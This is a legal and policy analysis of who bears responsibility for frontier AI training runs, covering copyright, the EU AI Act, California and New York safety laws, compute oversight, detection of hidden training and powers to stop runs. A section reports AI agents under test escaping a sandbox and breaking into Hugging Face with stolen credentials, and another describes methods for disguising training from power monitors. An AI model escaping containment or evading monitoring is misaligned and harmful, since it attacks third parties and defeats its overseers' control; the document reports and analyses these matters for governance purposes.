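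The answer could change if the infrastructure provider's employees do the copying. The court in *Cartoon Network* distinguished between commanding an automatic system and asking a person to make a copy. Kinko's lost a New York case in 1991 over course packs that its shops made by copying excerpts from books. Similarly, an engineer who copies a pirated dataset to faster disks at the lab's request has made a copy. Restarting a failed run is harder to classify. Faults often interrupt large runs, and each restart loads training data into memory again. If the provider's staff restarted a run by hand, a copyright owner could argue that they caused the new copies. A court might instead find that they were only resuming a job the lab had designed and started.

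Suppliers probably have more opportunities to give this kind of hands-on help on dedicated clusters, because their engineers may work with the lab every day. They have fewer when the lab runs its own jobs on bare servers.

The Times makes a broader claim, that Microsoft and OpenAI "jointly" infringed by storing and processing the datasets on Microsoft's machine. *Cartoon Network* is a serious obstacle to that claim if Microsoft only owned and maintained the machine. But the court left open whether a company might contribute so much to a copy that it is directly liable even though someone else made it. The Times's best argument for such liability would be that the two companies selected the data together. A custom network would help the Times much less, since Cablevision had designed an entire recording system and still won.

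In its public brief, Microsoft uses the volition argument only against the claim about LibGen downloads. The authors also accuse Microsoft in their complaint of copying books to create training datasets, and Microsoft relies mainly on fair use against that claim.

### Copies that Microsoft handed over

The authors' other direct claim does not depend on who ran the training job. Copyright owners have a separate right to control the distribution of copies, and Microsoft accepts that it gave OpenAI portions of the Bing index. According to PayAuthors, the authors argue in an October 24 brief that Microsoft infringed by distributing their books to OpenAI in exchange for something of value. They want Stein to judge the transfer separately from the training. They argue that delivering complete, unchanged copies of a book is not a new use of it, even if the recipient plans one. In their September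 motion, they compare this to paying a bootlegger to copy books for a customer who says he is a student.

Microsoft says the transfer was a step in training, so the same fair use analysis should apply. OpenAI used early portions of the index to test whether web data could improve its models. Microsoft also says the evidence is inconclusive on whether the index contained the authors' books. By its account, the authors' expert claimed to find 8 of their works in an earlier transfer and 24 in a later one. At the maximum award of $150,000 per work, Microsoft would owe at most $4.8 million for these works, assuming no overlap between the two transfers. It could owe much more if the authors won the right to represent a large class and many of its members' books were in the index.

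The newspapers' allegation that Microsoft secretly ran a web crawler for OpenAI also concerns Microsoft's own conduct. If Microsoft chose the sites and started the crawler, it would struggle to argue that OpenAI made the copies, though fair use might still protect it. But neither this claim nor the one about the Bing index depends on the supercomputer, because Microsoft could have done the same things for a lab that trained its models on another company's machines.

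## Who AI safety laws hold responsible for a training run

AI safety laws mostly establish who is responsible in advance by giving duties to a defined kind of company, whereas a court in a copyright case decides who is responsible after the copying has taken place. A legislature can give these duties to the company that trains the model, the company that owns the cluster or the company that rents it out. The last two are usually the same company, but an owner may instead lease its chips to a cloud company that rents them to a lab.

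The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all put their duties on the company that trains the model or puts it on the market. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set separate duties for developers, for companies with large clusters and for companies that rented computing to foreigners. Under all four, the duties don't depend on whether the cluster was built for one lab.

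| Law | Who has duties | Size threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market | 10²³ FLOP as a guide to what counts as general-purpose; above 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk | Duties for new models began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Above 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
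| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers, holders of large clusters, and US cloud companies with foreign customers | Above 10²⁶ operations for most models; 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters | Revoked |

Under the Commission's formula, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $11 million in computing and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $112 million, assuming H100s at 50% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Grok 4's training used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

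### The EU's two-part test

Owning a cluster meets neither part of the EU's definition of a "provider", but the definition is harder to apply when companies share the work of making and selling a model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines cover several such arrangements. If one company trains a model for another, which then sells it, the seller is the provider. If a developer uploads its model to someone else's online repository, the developer is still the provider, not the repository's operator. If several organisations develop a model together, their coordinator will usually be the provider, but the Commission would decide this case by case. This last example is the most relevant to joint engineering, because an infrastructure company whose staff help to make the model might look like a member of such a group, though it would be unlikely to count as the coordinator.

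The EU AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exceptions for open models. If training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities". The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross this threshold, which may be before training begins. The company can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing one.

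Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a company with a systemic-risk model to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. A lab that rents its cluster is therefore responsible for the security of a building it may not own or guard. The Act does not give the building's owner a matching duty, so the lab has to get the owner's cooperation by contract.

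### What counts as training in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers". The text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as a person, including a company, who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The developer must have used that much computing or intend to use it, so a lab that plans a run this large is covered from the first day, even if the total won't pass 10²⁶ for weeks.

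Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model when deploying it, and tell the state about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. A *large* frontier developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

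An infrastructure provider's revenue counts toward this test if the provider is an "affiliate" of the developer, meaning that one controls the other or both have the same owner. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would be a large developer if a big cloud company controlled it. It would not be one if it only rented a cluster from that company, even if the two had designed the cluster together and the start-up used no other.

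New York first passed its own law, the RAISE Act, and then amended it to copy most of California's. As first approved, the act covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amended version identifies large developers by California's revenue test instead of a test based on computing, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Dropping the cost threshold probably changed little, because a run of 10²⁶ operations already costs more than $100 million at the prices above.

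The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. It applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York, so a cluster's location could matter. The law would cover a lab that trained a model in a data center near Buffalo, even if the lab used the model only for its own research in another state. For a model on sale to New Yorkers, the cluster's location would hardly matter. In either case, the lab has the duties, not the data center's owner.

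A large developer must also file a statement with a New York state office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. If the lab is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it. An infrastructure provider with a large enough stake would appear on that list as an investor, but the law does not require the lab to name the companies that supply its computing.

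The penalty for not filing a statement is worded more broadly than the duty to file one. It applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the law does not define. An infrastructure provider that runs a lab's finished model for customers arguably operates it. But the penalty covers only a missing statement "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large developers, so the provider probably could not be penalized on that basis.

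California did not shift these duties to infrastructure providers in 2026. Its two main AI safety bills that September, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern organisations that check AI systems and companies' compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). No comparable federal law existed at the time, and both OpenAI and Governor Gavin Newsom called for national rules.

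By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify who is covered. A cluster's operator is an obvious candidate to verify this because it has the hardware figures in the Commission's formula, but the current law doesn't require it to calculate or report anything.

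### Executive Order 14110 and the owners of clusters

Biden's order is the main American precedent for giving infrastructure providers duties of their own. Section 4.2 covered three activities.

Companies developing or intending to develop very large models had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their security, the results of safety tests, and who owned and held the model's parameters. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

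Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if the cluster was unused or the owner did not know what its customers were doing. The initial definition covered machines in a single data center, connected at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that peak would take about 101,000 H100 chips at the speed used in the Commission's example. The machine Microsoft announced in 2020 would have reached just over 1% of the threshold, assuming its 10,000 GPUs were V100s. Colossus 1, with over 220,000 newer chips, would easily qualify today if its network met the definition.

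The word "possess" left some doubt about who had to report a dedicated cluster. If a lab is the only user of a machine for five years, both the lab and the owner might count as possessing it. A duplicate report would have done little harm, because the government wanted to know where the clusters were.

The order's third duty, on rented computing power, required the Commerce Department to propose a rule under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would also cover foreign resellers of US cloud services. It was an early version of the know-your-customer proposals that governments have considered since. The rule left out American customers because it relied on emergency powers Congress had given the president to deal with foreign threats.

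The three reports would have contained different information. A cluster's owner did not have to identify its users, and a rental report would not name an American lab. But if a lab reported the size of a training run, officials could compare it with the capacity of the clusters on their list. The Commerce Department started collecting information from developers in early 2024. It proposed the rental rule that January but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order.

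### One run under four laws

Suppose an infrastructure provider builds and owns a cluster of 120,000 H100s for an American lab with $2 billion in annual revenue. The lab chooses the data, writes the training code and runs the job for 50 days at 50% utilisation. The run uses about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, passing 10²⁵ on the second day and 10²⁶ on the twentieth.

The lab has duties under all three current laws if it sells the model in Europe, California and New York. The lab intended to pass every threshold from the start, so it cannot wait until the twentieth day to find out whether it is a frontier developer. Owning the cluster gives the infrastructure provider no duties under these laws. Under Executive Order 14110, the lab would have had to report the training, and the infrastructure provider would have had to report the cluster, which has a peak of about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second.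 The rental rule would not have applied, because the lab is American.

If the infrastructure provider's engineers fix slow network links and rewrite low-level code, raising utilisation from 40% to 50%, the run takes 50 days instead of 62.5. Their work does not affect whether the run meets the laws' computing thresholds, because the model has the same number of parameters and processes the same text, so training requires the same amount of arithmetic.

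An infrastructure provider probably does not become a developer by making a lab's chips work faster. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "trained", but most of the duties they place on developers would make little sense for a company that did only this work. It could not describe the model's intended uses or decide whether the model was safe to release. Giving the provider access to the model for this work doesn't count as deployment, because both laws exclude giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

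The law covers a person who uses, or intends to use, the computing power to train the model. That describes the lab better than the infrastructure provider, even if an engineer at the provider types the command that starts the job and so has literally "initiated" the training.

The result could be different if the infrastructure provider's engineers help choose the data and decide how the model should behave. Neither state's law limits a model to one developer. New York's definition of a "person" also includes a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could argue that the lab and the provider were a single developer. It would need evidence that the two companies made decisions about the model together. The months they spent designing the cluster would be weak evidence, since the lab could still have made every decision about the model alone.

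### When the owner of the cluster also sells the model

An infrastructure provider may also receive the finished model and sell access to it. Under California law, the lab deploys the model when it gives another company access to use it, so the lab must publish its report by then. The provider then makes the model available to thousands more customers, but this doesn't make the provider a frontier developer, because it hasn't trained anything.

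Many large cloud companies also train their own models. SB 53 requires "a frontier developer" to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, and the wording does not limit this to models the developer trained itself. Google, for example, trains Gemini and also sells access to Anthropic's Claude, so a literal reading might require Google to publish its own report on each new Claude model. A court would more likely conclude that one report from the company that trained the model is enough, especially since other duties in the law concern a developer's own models.

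An infrastructure provider that buys the model outright might have no duties under the law, even though it would then have the most power over the model. A buyer that had never trained a frontier model would not become a frontier developer by owning one, and the lab that sold the model would still count as its developer. In New York, the lab would have to renew its statement when ownership of the model changed.

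The EU's test handles a sale better because it depends partly on who places the model on the market. If the lab has already placed the model on the EU market, the lab stays responsible and the infrastructure provider is a reseller. If the infrastructure provider hired the lab to make the model and sells it under its own name, the infrastructure provider is responsible. Building a cluster or investing in a lab is not the same as hiring the lab to make a model, particularly if the lab also sells the model itself.

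The Commission's guidelines also cover the case where a lab clearly rules out any distribution or use of its model in the EU, but the infrastructure provider builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway. The infrastructure provider then counts as the model's provider under EU law. It would need technical details that only the lab may have, so it would be wise to get them before the launch.

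Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, for example to make it better at office work. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that does this becomes responsible for the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute (about 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this example). The American laws are less clear. Suppose the infrastructure provider fine-tunes the model with 10²⁴ operations. The modified model counts as a frontier model, because its total includes the lab's original run. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has used enough computing itself, and the provider used only 1% of the threshold. The provider is probably exempt, although a court could decide that the lab's computing counts towards the provider's total.

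Executive Order 14110 would have required the lab to report who held the model's parameters, so the government would have learned if the infrastructure provider had a copy. Selling the model would not have created a separate duty.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The case is a useful test of responsibility because OpenAI gets nearly all its computing from other companies, which a plaintiff could have sued instead if it thought ownership of the computers mattered.

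The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100" as defendants. Does are placeholders for defendants a plaintiff cannot yet identify, so the state could try to add a supplier later. But the complaint refers to all the defendants together as "OpenAI" and accuses them of the same conduct.

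California alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment without proper oversight. The state says hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and that the company learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing the investigation.

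All of these allegations concern decisions about testing, monitoring and public statements. The complaint's opening summary does not mention an infrastructure provider or who owned the computers. California refers to "OpenAI's research environment", which would be a natural description even if someone else owned every chip, because the sandbox is software and OpenAI decided what to run in it. OpenAI could have made the same mistakes on its own hardware or on servers it rented by the hour.

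In the statement Boone quotes, OpenAI didn't blame a supplier either. A spokesperson said the state had singled the company out over a problem every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards. New York's law expressly allows a large developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, but that law was not yet in force.

California based the suit on its general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The incident fits SB 53's reporting rules poorly. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model is one of the law's catastrophic risks only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The most plausible category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows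 a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even then, only OpenAI would have had to report the incident. An infrastructure provider that noticed the escape first could have reported it through the state's channel for the public, but SB 53 would not have required that.

Public nuisance law could reach an infrastructure provider more easily, because it isn't limited to developers. In *City of Modesto Redevelopment Agency v. Superior Court* (2004), a dry-cleaner pollution case, a California appeals court held that the critical question is whether a defendant created or helped create the nuisance, not whether it owned the property. The court distinguished companies that merely sold solvents from those that designed equipment to dump the waste or told customers to dump it. By analogy, a company that only supplied chips would be fairly safe. A company that had designed a defective sandbox for the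 lab, or had taken on monitoring the agents and ignored the alarms, would be at greater risk. The same would apply if the lab shared the hardware with other customers.

Other plaintiffs have also focused on developers. A coalition of 15 states addressed its demands about the break-in to OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In a separate suit, four private groups named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as "Frontier AI Companies" (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). Google and SpaceX supply computing to other labs, but the groups sued them over what the companies' own models might do. The groups did not name Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle.

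These choices of defendant are only limited evidence of what the law allows, since no court has ruled on them and plaintiffs often sue whoever is easiest to blame. California also has a practical reason to sue the developer. It wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests models, and that order would apply wherever OpenAI ran the tests. An order against the owner of one cluster would leave OpenAI free to run the same tests on another.

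## What an infrastructure provider can see and stop

AI safety laws depend heavily on developers to report their own training runs. Infrastructure providers are well placed to notice a run that a lab leaves out or understates, so researchers have proposed that they check on their customers for the government, as banks do. The EU, California and New York do not require this, but US export controls have begun to.

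### The banking model

A bank must verify its customers' identities, find out who ultimately owns a company that opens an account, and report suspicious transactions. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a similar know-your-customer (KYC) duty for suppliers of very large amounts of computing. Before a customer could pass a threshold set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the supplier would check its incorporation papers, directors and ultimate owners, and ask what it wanted the computing for. The supplier would also keep records, look for use that did not fit the stated purpose, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold near the amount of computing used for GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023.

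*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for the supplier. As a securer, it would protect models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it would record who used how much computing, so that investigators could consult the records after an accident. As a verifier, it would check what a lab had told the government against what the cluster had done. As an enforcer, it would limit or cut off a lab that broke the rules. Suppliers already do much of the first two jobs because they have to guard their buildings and bill their customers. Verifying and enforcing would often put a supplier in conflict with its customer.

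Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. It also led customers to hide more, for example by splitting their money into transactions below the $10,000 reporting limit, known as structuring.

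A lab could also split a training run by training a model halfway on one company's cluster, then copying the parameters to another's and finishing there, staying under the threshold at both. Heim and colleagues reply that a lab would need more than ten suppliers to hide a model ten times over the threshold, and that few companies have enough chips. But two would be enough for a model only slightly over it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such methods, finds that identity checks are simple for one supplier to carry out but hard to coordinate among several, since a customer one supplier rejects can try another.

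### What the supplier can observe

A supplier learns different things from a shared cloud than from a dedicated cluster it hands over as bare servers, where the lab installs and runs its own software.

| | Shared cloud | Dedicated cluster with lab-run software |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Needs checking, because customers can give false details | Known from the contract |
| Chips and hours | In the billing records | Number of chips known; hours of actual use less certain |
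| Power draw | Measurable by server, but the building's total mixes customers | The building's total may reflect one lab's work |
| Network traffic | Visible | Visible if the supplier still runs the network |
| Type of job | Inferred from traffic, power and readings from the chips | Inferred mainly from traffic and power |
| Code, data and parameters | Normally off limits | Off limits, and harder to reach |

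The main purpose of know-your-customer (KYC) checks is to establish a customer's identity, which is almost trivial when the customer has spent months negotiating for a whole cluster. The supplier might still not know who ultimately owns the lab, or whether the lab is letting someone else use the machine. Egan and Heim propose that suppliers look into such subletting. Identifying customers is much harder on a shared cloud. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) pessimistically assumes that a single actor may be coordinating all of a cloud company's customers.

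According to Heim and colleagues, customers can hardly falsify the number of chips they rent or the hours they pay for. But if a lab pays a flat fee for a dedicated cluster, the supplier does not need to count hours for the bill. The supplier can tell from the power draw whether the chips are busy, because a working server uses far more electricity than an idle one. However, power does not rise in exact proportion to the amount of arithmetic.

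A provider can learn more about the kind of work from network traffic. In a large training run, groups of chips exchange results in regular patterns that depend on how the lab has divided the model, and little data enters or leaves the cluster, while a cluster that answers users' requests sends and receives data all the time. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies in 2023 and 2024 and learned that providers often already collect this sort of information to improve their services.

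The supplier loses the most visibility when the lab runs its own software. On a managed cluster, the supplier can read counters in each chip that record how hard it is working and how quickly data moves through its memory. It can also see the job scheduler, and the operator of SAKURAONE was able to follow a project from initial training to refinement using scheduler data alone. On bare servers, the supplier can see neither the counters nor the scheduler unless the lab agrees to share them.

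Whether a lab rents cloud computing or uses a supercomputer built for it, its code and data are mostly hidden from the provider. Cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' code and data unless they need to in order to keep the system running or comply with the law. Some also offer confidential computing, in which the chip isolates the customer's work so that even the hardware's owner cannot read it. A supplier could therefore know that a lab is training a very large model without knowing whether the training data includes pirated novels or the DNA of viruses.

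### Estimating the largest possible run

Suppose a lab has the use of 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the same as an H100, and the supplier assumes that the chips average 40% of their peak. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the European Commission's formula gives:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A supplier can use its own records and a guess about utilisation to estimate the total compute a lab has used on a cluster, without looking at the lab's work. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. No single training run on that cluster can have used more than the total.

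The first estimate depends on a guess about utilisation. At 100% utilisation, which no lab achieves, the ceiling would be 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100's peak speed is also roughly twice as high on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers assumed here, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions that Inflection AI was already training a large model with 8-bit numbers in 2023. A cautious supplier would therefore put the ceiling at about 1.6 × 10²⁷, five times the first estimate.

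Even a loose ceiling is very useful for ruling customers out. The start-up in the earlier example, which rented 64 H100s for two weeks, could have used at most 7.7 × 10²² FLOP at the 16-bit speed, less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. A regulator could ignore that customer, and nearly everyone else on a shared cloud, without knowing anything about their work.

The ceiling is less useful for a dedicated cluster, because a lab with 100,000 chips could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation. The same chip-hours over the 90 days could have gone to one training run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to ten models trained with 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP each (all above the EU's threshold and below the American ones), or to serving customers, with no training at all. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the same amount of computation would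 cover about 1.6 quadrillion tokens of users' requests and answers.

Heim and colleagues want suppliers to record how fast a customer can compute as well as how much computing it has used, because a lab may do part of a run on another cluster. A lab that uses a 100,000-chip cluster for only three weeks may not reach the threshold there, but the cluster's speed suggests that the lab is working on something large.

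### Telling training from serving users

The supplier has to recognise the type of job to find out which of these things happened. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. They doubted that this would be good enough in practice, because the researchers who tested the classifiers had mostly run the jobs themselves under controlled conditions, and because a false report to a regulator is serious. If a cloud company wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 large customers, it would report 50 innocent ones.

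The larger doubt was whether providers could detect customers who disguise their work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had systematically tested this. Several groups then did. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested a classifier on operators who were trying to deceive it. Other researchers studied electricity use, which an outsider can measure without access to the lab's software.

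In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. From five seconds of data, their method distinguished training from inference and from other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. Training was easiest to recognise when the software was adjusting the model's parameters.

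A supplier with 100,000 chips would want to detect training without attaching a probe to each one. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for training in the power draw of a whole facility, which rises and falls as thousands of chips go through each step together. In simulations, a meter taking two readings per second was enough to detect at least 96% of training runs that an operator had declared as inference but made no effort to disguise, with a 1% false alarm rate.

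Only one of eight simulated ways to hide a training run worked. The operator had to vary the amount of work in each step so much that the rhythm disappeared. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. If the same increase applied to the 100,000-chip cluster, a 90-day run would take between 174 and 330 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that would add roughly $400 million to $1.2 billion to a $432 million bill.

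This method suits dedicated clusters particularly well. If one lab has the whole building, the power readings don't mix its training with other customers' jobs, and the method works no matter who installed the software. The meter's position could matter if the site uses batteries to smooth its power swings, as Microsoft has done. A meter between the batteries and the chips would then give a clearer reading than one at the grid connection.

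A bigger problem may be that training and inference are becoming harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, which labs use to improve a model's reasoning, the model first produces many answers, which is inference, and the software then adjusts the parameters according to how good the answers were. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) counts a five-second recording as training only if it contains at least one complete adjustment, and a reinforcement learning run might go much longer than five seconds without one. The paper also tries a detector that learns what the declared job looks like without any examples of training. To fool it, a lab would have to imitate that specific job, which is presumably harder than just not looking like training.

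### Renting chips to foreign developers

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but for years a Chinese developer could legally rent the same chips in another country. In January 2026 the Commerce Department still did not consider cloud computing services exports, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). American officials have tried several ways to address this, most of them unfinished.

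In May 2025 the department issued guidance based on older weapons rules. It warned companies that they might need a licence to supply chips, or help with using them, if they knew the chips would train an AI model for a Chinese company and that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance did not cover ordinary commercial training. A cloud company would also rarely know what a customer's model was for, because that is the hardest kind of information for it to check.

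The cloud rule that the department proposed in January 2024, partly to carry out Biden's executive order, would also have made US companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers. The identity checks came from an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so the department could still finalize them after he revoked Biden's order, but it apparently had not by December 2026. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act that would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill suggests that companies had no general duty to report.

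The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether the department has the power to regulate rentals. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. It would extend export controls to remote access if the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced their own version in December 2025. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill was still going through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). If the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

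The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, acted without waiting for the bill. Its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data center that will supply "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers must investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns or controls them. This is very close to the know-your-customer duty that Egan and Heim proposed, but it applies only abroad.

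"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, less than a fortieth of the threshold in the American safety laws.

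The rule is based on what a supplier knows best, the size of the hardware and the customer's identity. The supplier does not have to find out how large a training run is or whether the customer is training at all. The rule applies whether or not the data center was built for one customer, and it adds up the capacity of linked data centers. But it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media. To rely on that exemption, a supplier has to know what the chips are doing, and a customer who runs its own software could easily mislabel the job. Data centers that already served customers covered by the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

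The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States. These account for about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips, according to a Center for Technology and Statecraft report cited in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). The report estimates that ByteDance accounts for most of this, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top chips, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. The American cloud companies that rent out the chips could give the exact number from their billing records, but nobody has required them to report it.

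### The power to stop a run

Heim and colleagues consider cutting off a customer "highly feasible", because the supplier controls the hardware and the systems that grant access to it. To block a single model, the supplier would have to look at the customer's code or data to know which job to stop. On a dedicated cluster where the lab runs its own software, the supplier may only be able to disconnect the network or the power, which would also stop harmless jobs.

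Stopping a run for good is also harder than interrupting it. Faults interrupt large runs so often that labs regularly save their progress and design their software to restart. A lab with a recent copy of the parameters could continue on another cluster if it found one large enough. The supplier could prevent this only if it held the sole copy on its own disks and refused to hand it over, and a lab would be unwise to keep its only copy there.

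The contract determines whether the supplier may stop a run, and a lab that takes a whole cluster for years may have negotiated protection against sudden suspension. Even a right to end the agreement is not much use in an emergency, because it can require long notice. SpaceX and Anthropic agreed on 90 days, which is longer than the 50-day run in the earlier example.

A law or court order could override the contract, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority in the United States to make a supplier stop a foreign customer's training because the model might later be dangerous. The safety laws that California and New York have since passed did not create that authority.

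Cutting off the only tenant of a dedicated cluster would end the owner's income from it, which for 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour is $4.8 million a day. A cloud company with thousands of customers can lose one with little effect on its revenue. The cluster's owner might also have to pay damages if the cutoff proved unjustified. The internet provider Cox was far readier to disconnect subscribers for unpaid bills than for copyright infringement, which suggests that companies free to choose use this power more readily to protect revenue than to stop misuse.

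The supplier may even want the run to succeed, because it has invested in the lab or sells the finished model. The supplier that knows its customer best may therefore be the least willing to report the lab. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such partnerships, and name Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic as examples. They recommend more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and rules to keep the companies independent of each other. However, a dedicated cluster doesn't always come with an investment.

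The lab can act faster and more precisely than its infrastructure supplier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its staff can identify the job causing trouble and leave the others running, which a supplier generally can't do.

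OpenAI can stop a problem itself only if somebody there notices it and gives the order, and California alleges that the company missed the Hugging Face break-in until the victim reported it. A supplier can disconnect the cluster, which is crude but would still work if the lab had missed the danger or refused to act. Someone would have to tell the supplier what was wrong, because power and traffic readings would probably not have distinguished that attack from an ordinary test.

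### Privacy and trade secrets

Labs have good reasons not to want their suppliers to watch them. The size and timing of training runs can reveal when a new model is coming and how much a lab is spending on it. Some suppliers are also competitors, as Google and SpaceX are to Anthropic, so a rule requiring them to study Anthropic's work more closely would give them information they could use against the company.

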